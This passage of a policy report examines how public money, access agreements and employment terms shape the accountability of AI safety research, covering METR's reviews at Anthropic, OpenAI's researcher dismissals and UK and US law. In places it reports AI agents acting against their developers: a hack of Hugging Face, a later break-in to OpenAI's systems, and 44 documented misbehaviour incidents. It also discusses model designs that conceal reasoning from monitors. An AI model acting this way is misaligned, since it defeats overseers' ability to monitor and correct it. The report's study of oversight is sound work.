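The wage effect occurs whoever receives the money, so it is not an argument for or against funding companies. It matters most when a budget goes mainly on salaries. If AI agents take over more of the experiments, a larger share of the budget will go on computing, and the scarcity of researchers will have less effect on what a grant can buy.

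### Whether public money replaces company money

A subsidy can leave a company's total research unchanged if the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 studies of whether public money replaces private money in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). In 11 of them, it did to some extent. This was more common in studies of individual firms than in studies of whole industries or countries.

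Simply comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms can mislead, because officials tend to pick firms that were about to expand anyway. To avoid this, Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini's *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014) compared Italian firms that narrowly won a regional research subsidy with firms that narrowly missed it. Small firms that won increased their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while large firms showed no significant increase.

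The evidence from defence research is more encouraging. The United States spent $78.1bn on it in 2016, more than seven times as much as the rest of the OECD combined, according to The National Interest's *Note to Trump*. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Research employment also rose, so higher pay does not explain the whole increase.

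Frontier developers resemble the large Italian firms more than the small ones, because lack of money does not limit their safety research. The defence result may not apply to them either. A company that does military research has a reason to add its own money, because it can hope to sell the resulting aircraft to the government, but a government that pays for a study of how models deceive their overseers is unlikely to make a large purchase afterwards. A subsidy to a frontier developer therefore looks more likely than a grant to a small nonprofit or start-up to replace the recipient's own spending, unless the terms require work that the developer had clearly decided against.

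### Matched money and donated computing in AI safety

The Alignment Project is the best-documented case of companies adding money to a public programme in this field. OpenAI's contribution paid for more projects but did not reduce what the government spent, so the public got more research for the same money. It is not known whether OpenAI would otherwise have given the same sum to other outside researchers. If it would have, its contribution increased the fund but not the total funding for the field.

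Donated computing is harder to value. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project up to £5m in credits, and credits are normally stated at list price. Large customers negotiate discounts. If they usually pay 40% less (an invented figure), the same computing would cost them £3m. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the gift might cost Amazon only £1m in electricity and wear. Researchers who would have spent just £2m of a £5m cash grant on computing would value the credits at little more than £2m.

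These figures measure different things. The cost to the donor measures the company's generosity, while the saving to the public depends on what the project would otherwise have bought. British charity accounting rules take the second approach and value a donated service at what the charity would have paid for an equivalent one on the open market. A pooled fund could report credits in the same way, counting only those that researchers used. When computing is scarce, a gift of credits may cost the donor nearly the full price because it has to turn away paying customers, but the credits are still worth no more to researchers who did not need them.

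Public computing is expensive and can arrive late. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) puts the cost of building Britain's next national supercomputer and running it for five years at up to £750m. The present machine is due to close 13 months before its replacement can start. The same audit reports that the public funder decided to take a research aircraft out of service after £46m of the £49m budget for upgrading it had been spent. A fair comparison would weigh contractors' failures against public failures like these.

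### Overheads and a proper comparison

Overhead rates can make one organisation look cheaper than another when it is not. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) normally pays 80% of the full cost of a university project, so research that costs £1.25m appears in UKRI's accounts as a £1m grant. The university covers the other £250,000, often from student fees or other public money. A company's price usually includes all its overheads and a profit. Even two contractors may be hard to compare. GAO has noted that US accounting standards give the contractors that run the weapons laboratories some freedom over what they class as overhead.

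Bruce and de Figueiredo note that academics have done comparatively little work on how effective governments' own research is, although the US government spent over $36bn on research by its own staff in 2018. The sums that AISI and its partners have announced do not show which arrangement is cheapest either, because they are only totals and averages per project. The cost of a unit of research depends on what each project delivered and who else paid for it.

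The National Audit Office found that benefit-cost ratios were of little use for choosing between novel research projects, because nobody can convincingly value the results in advance. A comparison would therefore have to start with work that several bodies could do in the same form. For example, AISI, a developer and an outside evaluator could each test copies of a model with deliberately planted faults. They would record staff hours, price their computing at a common rate, include overheads and the cost of managing the contract, and report how many faults they found. This would give a cost per fault found and a measure of thoroughness, which an ordinary contract cannot specify.

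AISI could find out what research would have happened without Alignment Project grants by following the 41 shortlisted teams that did not receive one. If most of them did the research with other money, the grants added less research than they paid for. Donors could help by publishing what they spent on outside safety research in the years before and after they joined, with cash and computing listed separately.

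## Can the public hold a private research performer to account?

Mark Bovens's definition of accountability gives four checks on whether public money makes a company accountable: who must explain their conduct, to whom, with what information, and with what consequences.

Suppose that researchers fail to notice a dangerous ability in an AI model. They might work for a company with a government grant, for a company that has agreed to let AISI test its models, or for AISI itself.

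| | Who must explain | To whom | With what information | With what consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a company | The company | The department that pays | Cost claims, progress reports and anything else the grant terms require | The department can stop paying or demand its money back |
| Access agreement | The company | AISI | The models and records the company agrees to share | AISI can object or publish, but cannot impose a penalty |
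| State institute | AISI's leaders and their minister | Parliament, auditors and members of the public | Official records, except those that security or commercial exemptions protect | Ministers can replace the leaders or cut the budget, and Parliament can embarrass ministers |

A company with a grant answers to the department that awarded it, and the department answers to Parliament. The National Audit Office can inspect documents that grant recipients hold. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee questions the department's most senior official and can call company executives, as it did with Serco and other outsourcing firms in 2013.

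Members of the public have weaker rights. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to public authorities, so anyone can ask a department for its copy of a company's progress report. The Act doesn't cover the company's test records unless the company holds them on the department's behalf. In the US, universities can face stricter disclosure rules than companies. After a dispute over Harvard's air pollution data, Congress gave the public a right to request the data behind federally funded findings that an agency uses to make regulations. That right covers grants to universities, hospitals and nonprofits, but not normally grants to companies.

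The threat of having to repay a grant deters some kinds of misconduct much better than others. A company that cares only about money will behave honestly when the grant, multiplied by the chance that the government discovers the misconduct, is greater than what the company would gain from it. If the grant is £2m, a company tempted to skip £500,000 of the work will do it properly when the chance of discovery is above one in four. But if an honest report would delay a product and cost the company £50m, the threat of repaying £2m would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Damage to the company's reputation may deter it more, provided outsiders learn what happened.

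The duty to explain is also limited to the funded project. Even if a company accounted for every hour it spent on a public project about monitoring AI agents, the department would have no right to ask how the company monitors its own agents.

### AISI's agreements with developers

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these have no legal force. They describe broad aims, such as sharing information about risks. Most of the detailed terms, such as how long before release AISI receives a model, are unpublished.

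AISI publishes many of its findings. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests on named Anthropic and OpenAI models. It withholds some details that could help people misuse a model or that would reveal commercial secrets. Developers receive AISI's findings and decide for themselves whether to release the model. AISI is not a regulator and does not certify any model as safe.

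If a developer refuses access, AISI cannot fine it or delay the launch. Politicians can complain, as 60 British parliamentarians did in August 2025 in an open letter that Google was free to ignore. They accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge by not publishing details of its safety tests when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March.

The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

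In return for access, AISI offers developers free expert testing by staff who know about threats that governments keep secret. A company therefore has good reason to cooperate while the tests are useful to it, but less reason if it expects a result that would delay a launch.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders' closest looks inside frontier developers have used no public money. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

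In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduced METR's summary of what it could examine. It included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- measures of training computing and of how efficiently Anthropic used it
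- staff numbers, and which employees were responsible for which advances
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which excluded some sensitive topics

Anthropic provided most of what METR requested but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR.

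METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still describe how much access it had and disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, which they did. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

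Explaining the redactions, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the information commercially sensitive and said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

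The safety reason is plausible, but the company also has a commercial reason to redact the same material, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to a particular redaction. Readers can see the headline estimate that Anthropic's index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but not METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. A government deciding how quickly to act would need that analysis most, and METR was not confident in its conclusion that there would be no major bottlenecks in the next 12 months.

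### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR reviewed the AI research section of the February report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). The section relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

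The August report described AI as significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet doubling its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public version and a confidential one, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This does not prove that Anthropic misled anyone. The speed of research and the rate at which models improve are different measures, and METR's estimate included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had also been unusually open, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* thezvi credited it with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But the August report was 186 pages long, and a reader without internal data could not have discovered that it understated the acceleration.

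In Bovens's terms, Anthropic explained itself, and METR asked questions and passed judgement. METR could not impose any consequence, such as requiring Anthropic to correct the August report.

Outsiders can examine a company's internal data without heavy redaction. In early 2026 METR also assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, which must have been embarrassing for the companies. But a list of failures is probably less useful to a competitor than the methods that make research faster.

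### What OpenAI let investigators examine

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack was much shorter. Two METR employees and a METR contractor, Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could read the agents' logs only while there. OpenAI eventually gave them more than 1,000 very long transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

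OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They came back twice because they still had questions, and they received more complete transcripts only on the third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that their view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the investigators would probably have published a less accurate account.

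The investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts, so they used AI models to analyse them. These models often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying too readily. So even if a company hands over many records, investigators may be unable to check them properly.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said that the outside investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

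According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a proper investigation would need to let outside experts run the AI models involved and analyse the training data, so that they can look for the causes of the behaviour as well as describe it.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. AISI faces the same pressure because it also needs companies to keep inviting it.

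Donors rather than taxpayers funded both investigations, so charitable money can pay for scrutiny that embarrasses a powerful company. But the investigations depended heavily on their scope, the time allowed and the completeness of the records, all of which the companies largely controlled. A government grant alone would not change this. The funder would have to settle these terms before paying, including a right to more time if the first records were incomplete.

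### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began giving outsiders access for longer periods. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. Other evaluators start with much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

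OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if the models did so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

The evaluators can examine unreleased models and talk to researchers. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. The evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also criticised the terms.

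An evaluator can do excellent research on a model without holding the company to account. To find out whether a company broke a promise about safety tests, somebody has to see what its managers knew and when they decided to launch. Internal messages may be better evidence of that than any experiment on the finished model. A public funder that wants accountability would have to ask for access to records of decisions as well as models.

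### The Building Research Establishment

AI evaluation is too new to show what happens when a private tester depends for decades on the companies it tests, but the Building Research Establishment (BRE) has a much longer history. It began as a government research station in 1921 and became Britain's leading authority on fire safety in buildings. After the government privatised it in 1997, BRE continued to advise the government while manufacturers paid it to test their products.

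In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread rapidly through the cladding and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its final report, published in September 2024, that unprofessional conduct, poor oversight and a lack of scientific rigour had marred much of BRE's fire testing of external walls. It also found that BRE had put its commercial interests and its wish to accommodate customers ahead of rigour, and that its staff had advised manufacturers on how to meet the test criteria.

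Celotex made most of the insulation used on the tower. In 2014 it passed a large fire test at BRE with a wall that had fire-resistant boards at critical points. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit in this and that its test report did not mention the boards. Anyone who relied on the report would have believed that an ordinary wall with this insulation had passed.

Privatisation cannot explain all of this, because the inquiry traced the poor work back to 1991, six years before BRE left government ownership. After 1997, BRE had no shareholders looking for dividends, because its owner was a nonprofit body that later became a charitable trust. But it still needed fees from manufacturers, so being a nonprofit did not protect it from commercial pressure. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of that pressure, though it still needs those companies to let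 it in.

The government also failed to act on research it had paid for. In 2001 BRE tested cladding of the type later used on Grenfell Tower, and it burned violently. The department responsible for building safety did not tighten the rules, and because it kept the result confidential, nobody outside could ask why.

The public learned most of this from a statutory inquiry that could compel people to produce documents and give evidence. It reported seven years after the fire and 23 years after the cladding test. If BRE had published complete test reports, with drawings and photographs of each wall, other engineers could have noticed the extra boards. The equivalent for an AI model would be a record of the exact version tested, its safeguards, every failed run and any help the tester gave the developer.

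### Public bodies that can refuse to answer

State research bodies can also be hard to question. When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, the government left it outside the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small agency that needed to move quickly and take risks. Critics pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, must answer requests under the equivalent US law.

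ARIA still submits annual accounts to Parliament, the National Audit Office audits them, and the agency chooses to publish information about its programmes. Anyone can also ask a government department or a university for its correspondence with ARIA. But nobody has a legal right to ARIA's own records of why it rejected a proposal or how it handled a conflict of interest. For example, a journalist could not use the Freedom of Information Act to ask ARIA for the minutes of its board's discussion of Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic.

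ARIA has put £59m into its Safeguarded AI programme and is a partner in the Alignment Project. The public could learn more about a safety grant from an ordinary department than about an identical one from ARIA.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release details. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are demanding or whether officials treat every company alike.

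AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act because it is part of a government department. But the department can withhold information to protect national security or commercial interests, or because a company gave it in confidence. Anyone who thinks a refusal is wrong can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. People cannot use this process to challenge a refusal by METR or Anthropic.

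### Secrecy that protects the public

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody build one, and a report on an unrepaired weakness in a company's computers could help hackers. If Anthropic is right about the roadmap, publishing all of METR's evidence would also speed up the research that METR was worried about.

These are good reasons not to publish a report, but much weaker reasons to keep it from every public authority. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies involved also care about their intellectual property. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, examines secret work by the intelligence agencies and publishes reports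 with sensitive passages removed.

A similar committee could read the full version of METR's report on Anthropic and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. In the United States, thezvi endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would let somebody with public authority check both the company and METR. However, the public would still have to trust the committee, and politicians may lack the technical knowledge to ask good questions. AISI's staff could advise them, since they understand the subject and many already work with sensitive information.

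Supporters of private research also reply that public bodies bury results themselves, and the cladding test of 2001 is a clear example. Public ownership therefore does not guarantee accountability, but it usually brings an auditor, a parliamentary committee and a right to request records. A private performer has none of these unless a law or a contract provides them.

A government could secure some accountability through its grant terms. The terms could state that a company holds the test records on the department's behalf, which would bring them under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to the usual exemptions. The government could also give the National Audit Office a technical adviser and require the company to report serious incidents during the project. But a frontier developer does not need the grant and could decline it to avoid these terms. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member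 of the US Congress, wants a law that makes companies report such incidents whether or not they take public money.

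## Who hires and dismisses the researchers

Auditors and outside evaluators often need a company's own researchers to tell them where to look. If the researchers expect to be fired for this, many will keep quiet without the company having to censor any papers.

Even rare dismissals can discourage researchers from talking to outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would lose £500,000 in company shares if dismissed, and thinks there is a 1% chance that phoning an evaluator would lead to dismissal. The expected cost of the call is £5,000. If some colleagues then lose their jobs after talking to outsiders, and the researcher's estimate rises to 10%, the expected cost becomes £50,000. Vague rules also discourage staff, who must guess which conversations are safe.

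Employers and funders can also influence research less openly. Whoever appoints a director can choose someone who shares their views, and may never need to give an order. A funder can let a two-year contract run out without accusing the researcher of wrongdoing. When a researcher is seconded to another organisation, the host directs the daily work, but the home employer still decides on pay and promotion.

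A company can also move people or change whom they report to. In 2026 OpenAI broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and called this streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It also placed its safety team under its research leadership, reasoning that safety staff would then influence a model from the start. Critics replied that a team inside the research division has less power to delay a product, according to the same article.

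### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

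The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had earlier led a paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They argued that developers should preserve it because people can read it to check what a model is doing. Over the summer, some AI company staff discussed new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning.

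Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and later wrote a similar one with some colleagues. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the Signal app to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

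| | The reason the researcher reports hearing | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | It had not approved Signal, but using Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
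| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to the recruiting inbox and did not remove her access when she asked the IT department to. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

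OpenAI confirmed the dismissals in a statement on 9 October. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, according to Financial Express. It denied that raising safety concerns or speaking out had played any part. It also said all three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company did not say what information they had mishandled (Associated Press, 2026).

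### What the letter asked for

In a four-page letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board and its safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi.

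OpenAI has conceded nothing about the dismissals, but it told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Publicly, it committed to outside assessors and said that keeping models open to monitoring would need a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

### What remains unproven

The public evidence doesn't show whether any of the three passed on a secret. The messages that disappeared might have cleared the researchers or proved the company right. Korbak calls using disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but an employer investigating a leak would also have good reason to worry about it.

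OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism before this. While still employed there, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say it. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. It would be odd for the company to then dismiss people merely for holding those views. It had more to lose from their contact with outsiders who might learn technical secrets.

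Anthropic is secretive too, and keeps its model designs from METR for fear of leaks. Companies fear that evaluators' staff could take what they learn to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The researchers' case is strongest on procedure. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, which had hired Greenblatt as a contractor, so some contact between the two men was part of Korbak's job. An employer with strong evidence could have given each researcher a written account of the breach without releasing it to the press. thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company may have legal and practical reasons for its public silence.

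Past events make many outsiders sceptical. OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says the real reason was a security warning he had taken to the board. But that disputed dismissal is weak evidence about the 2026 case. Both accounts there could be partly true, because a company may dismiss a troublesome employee for a real breach that it would have forgiven in somebody else.

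The effect on colleagues is the same whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from an interested party, though one would expect such fear after three abrupt dismissals with no public explanation. An independent, anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence.

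### What happened next

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter containing 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but such a letter does not oblige a company to reply.

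OpenAI brought in outside assessors in November, as the letter had asked, but the company approves in advance which employees they may talk to. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore cannot quietly report a problem through Apollo.

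OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi also reports that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company against rumours, but a researcher's true, undocumented account may never reach the public. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

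These rules are clearer than the ones the dismissed researchers describe, and staff who follow them should face little risk. But they mainly protect speech by people whom management has already chosen.

### What the law protects

The legal position of a safety researcher depends heavily on the employer and the country.

| Researcher | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor in the US | Tenure strictly limits the grounds for dismissal | Most American academics do not have tenure |
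| Academic in Britain | May put forward unpopular opinions without risking the job | Genuine redundancy, for example when a grant ends |
| AISI scientist | Appointment on merit, ordinary employment rights and a complaints route under the Civil Service Code | Little freedom to criticise government policy in public |
| Company researcher in Britain | Employer needs a fair reason for dismissal after a qualifying period | No right to choose or publish research |
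| Company researcher in California | Employer may not punish certain reports of danger or lawbreaking | Employer can dismiss for almost any other reason, or none |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some company researchers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage in a single incident.

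SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have been protected, even if he had used them to warn of a catastrophe. Balesni's discussions with an executive might have been protected, but only if he reasonably believed that what OpenAI was already doing was dangerous enough. It is less clear whether the law would protect a proposal about designs that companies should avoid in future.

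Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The law also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so the case is unlikely to establish why the three researchers lost their jobs. But it shows why SB 53's protection for reports to the attorney general matters. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages,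 and employees may be the only other people who know what is missing.

In Britain, a company or government researcher can challenge an unfair dismissal after two years in the job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Failing to renew a fixed-term contract counts as a dismissal, so researchers on these contracts also have some protection. Whistleblowers are protected from their first day. The law covers reports of matters including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. It can protect a disclosure to an outsider under strict conditions, but it does not protect anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure, which matters at AISI because some staff handle official secrets.

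AISI's scientists also benefit from rules on hiring. The law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions for some short appointments and secondments. Ministers do not normally choose or dismiss individual officials. A scientist whose manager told them to mislead the public about a test result could complain under the Civil Service Code and take the complaint to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Code is much less useful to a scientist who thinks AISI is studying the wrong risk. It also does not stop ministers from closing a programme or moving the whole institute, as they did in July.

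American tenure gives much stronger protection, but to a minority. According to the American Association of University Professors, about 24% of US academics had full-time tenured posts in the autumn of 2021, and 68% had posts that could not lead to tenure. Britain ended tenure for new academic appointments in the late 1980s. Parliament replaced part of it with a duty to ensure that academics can question received wisdom without risking their jobs.

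None of these laws would give an AI company's researcher the freedom of a tenured professor. Whistleblowing laws protect people only if they recognise a particular danger or offence and report it to the right person. Early safety research is often only a suspicion that a method will fail, and a company can end the work then without breaking any law. A public funder could ask for more in its contract, such as written reasons and an independent appeal before a company removes a researcher from a publicly funded project. The company could still dismiss the researcher after following these steps.

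### Facebook and the Munich ethics institute

A donor can influence posts without employing anyone. In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5m over five years for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. The university appointed Christoph Lütge, its professor of business ethics, as director.

In December that year the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on the contract, which named Lütge as director and required the university to get Facebook's agreement to replace him. Facebook was to pay in yearly instalments of $1.5m and could decide to stop.

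The university had presented the money as support without further conditions. It maintained that the institute was independent, that Facebook did not influence its research, and that it would publish its results openly. There is no public evidence that Facebook used either power. Lütge was already a professor at the university, so losing the directorship would not have ended his academic career.

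The two clauses still gave Facebook influence, even with a promise not to interfere with individual papers. The university would have needed Facebook's agreement to appoint a harsher critic of social media to run the institute. The yearly decision on payment mattered most for junior researchers, whose jobs were likely to depend on the next instalment. They could write freely about Facebook and still wonder whether there would be money to employ them the following year.

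A company may understandably want such terms because it is giving money on the strength of its trust in a particular scholar and does not want to fund a stranger for four more years. A narrower clause could meet that concern by letting the donor withdraw if the named director leaves, with enough notice to pay existing staff, while the university alone chooses the successor. A binding commitment for all five years would have protected the junior researchers even better.

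A joint institute for AI safety would face the same choice. Companies might reasonably join discussions of what skills the director needs, but a veto over the appointment would let them exclude the candidates most likely to test their models rigorously.

### What the pay gap does

Public bodies can appoint researchers but often cannot afford the ones they want. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a permanent post leading its research on language models, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, and in 2025 it advertised posts at up to about £145,000.

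The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5m per employee that year. That is around £1.1m, roughly ten times the top of the Turing Institute's range, and it excludes salary. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's average covers the whole company and is raised by a few huge awards, while the Turing figure is for one senior job. Even so, the gap is far larger than the roughly 25% that the biologists in Stern's study gave up for the right to publish.

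High pay also makes dismissal a stronger threat. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that workers who earn much more than they could elsewhere take more care not to be dismissed, because they have more to lose. A good AI researcher who loses one job can usually find another well-paid one quickly, which weakens the threat. But a dismissed researcher usually loses any shares not yet fully earned, and a new employer may not replace them.

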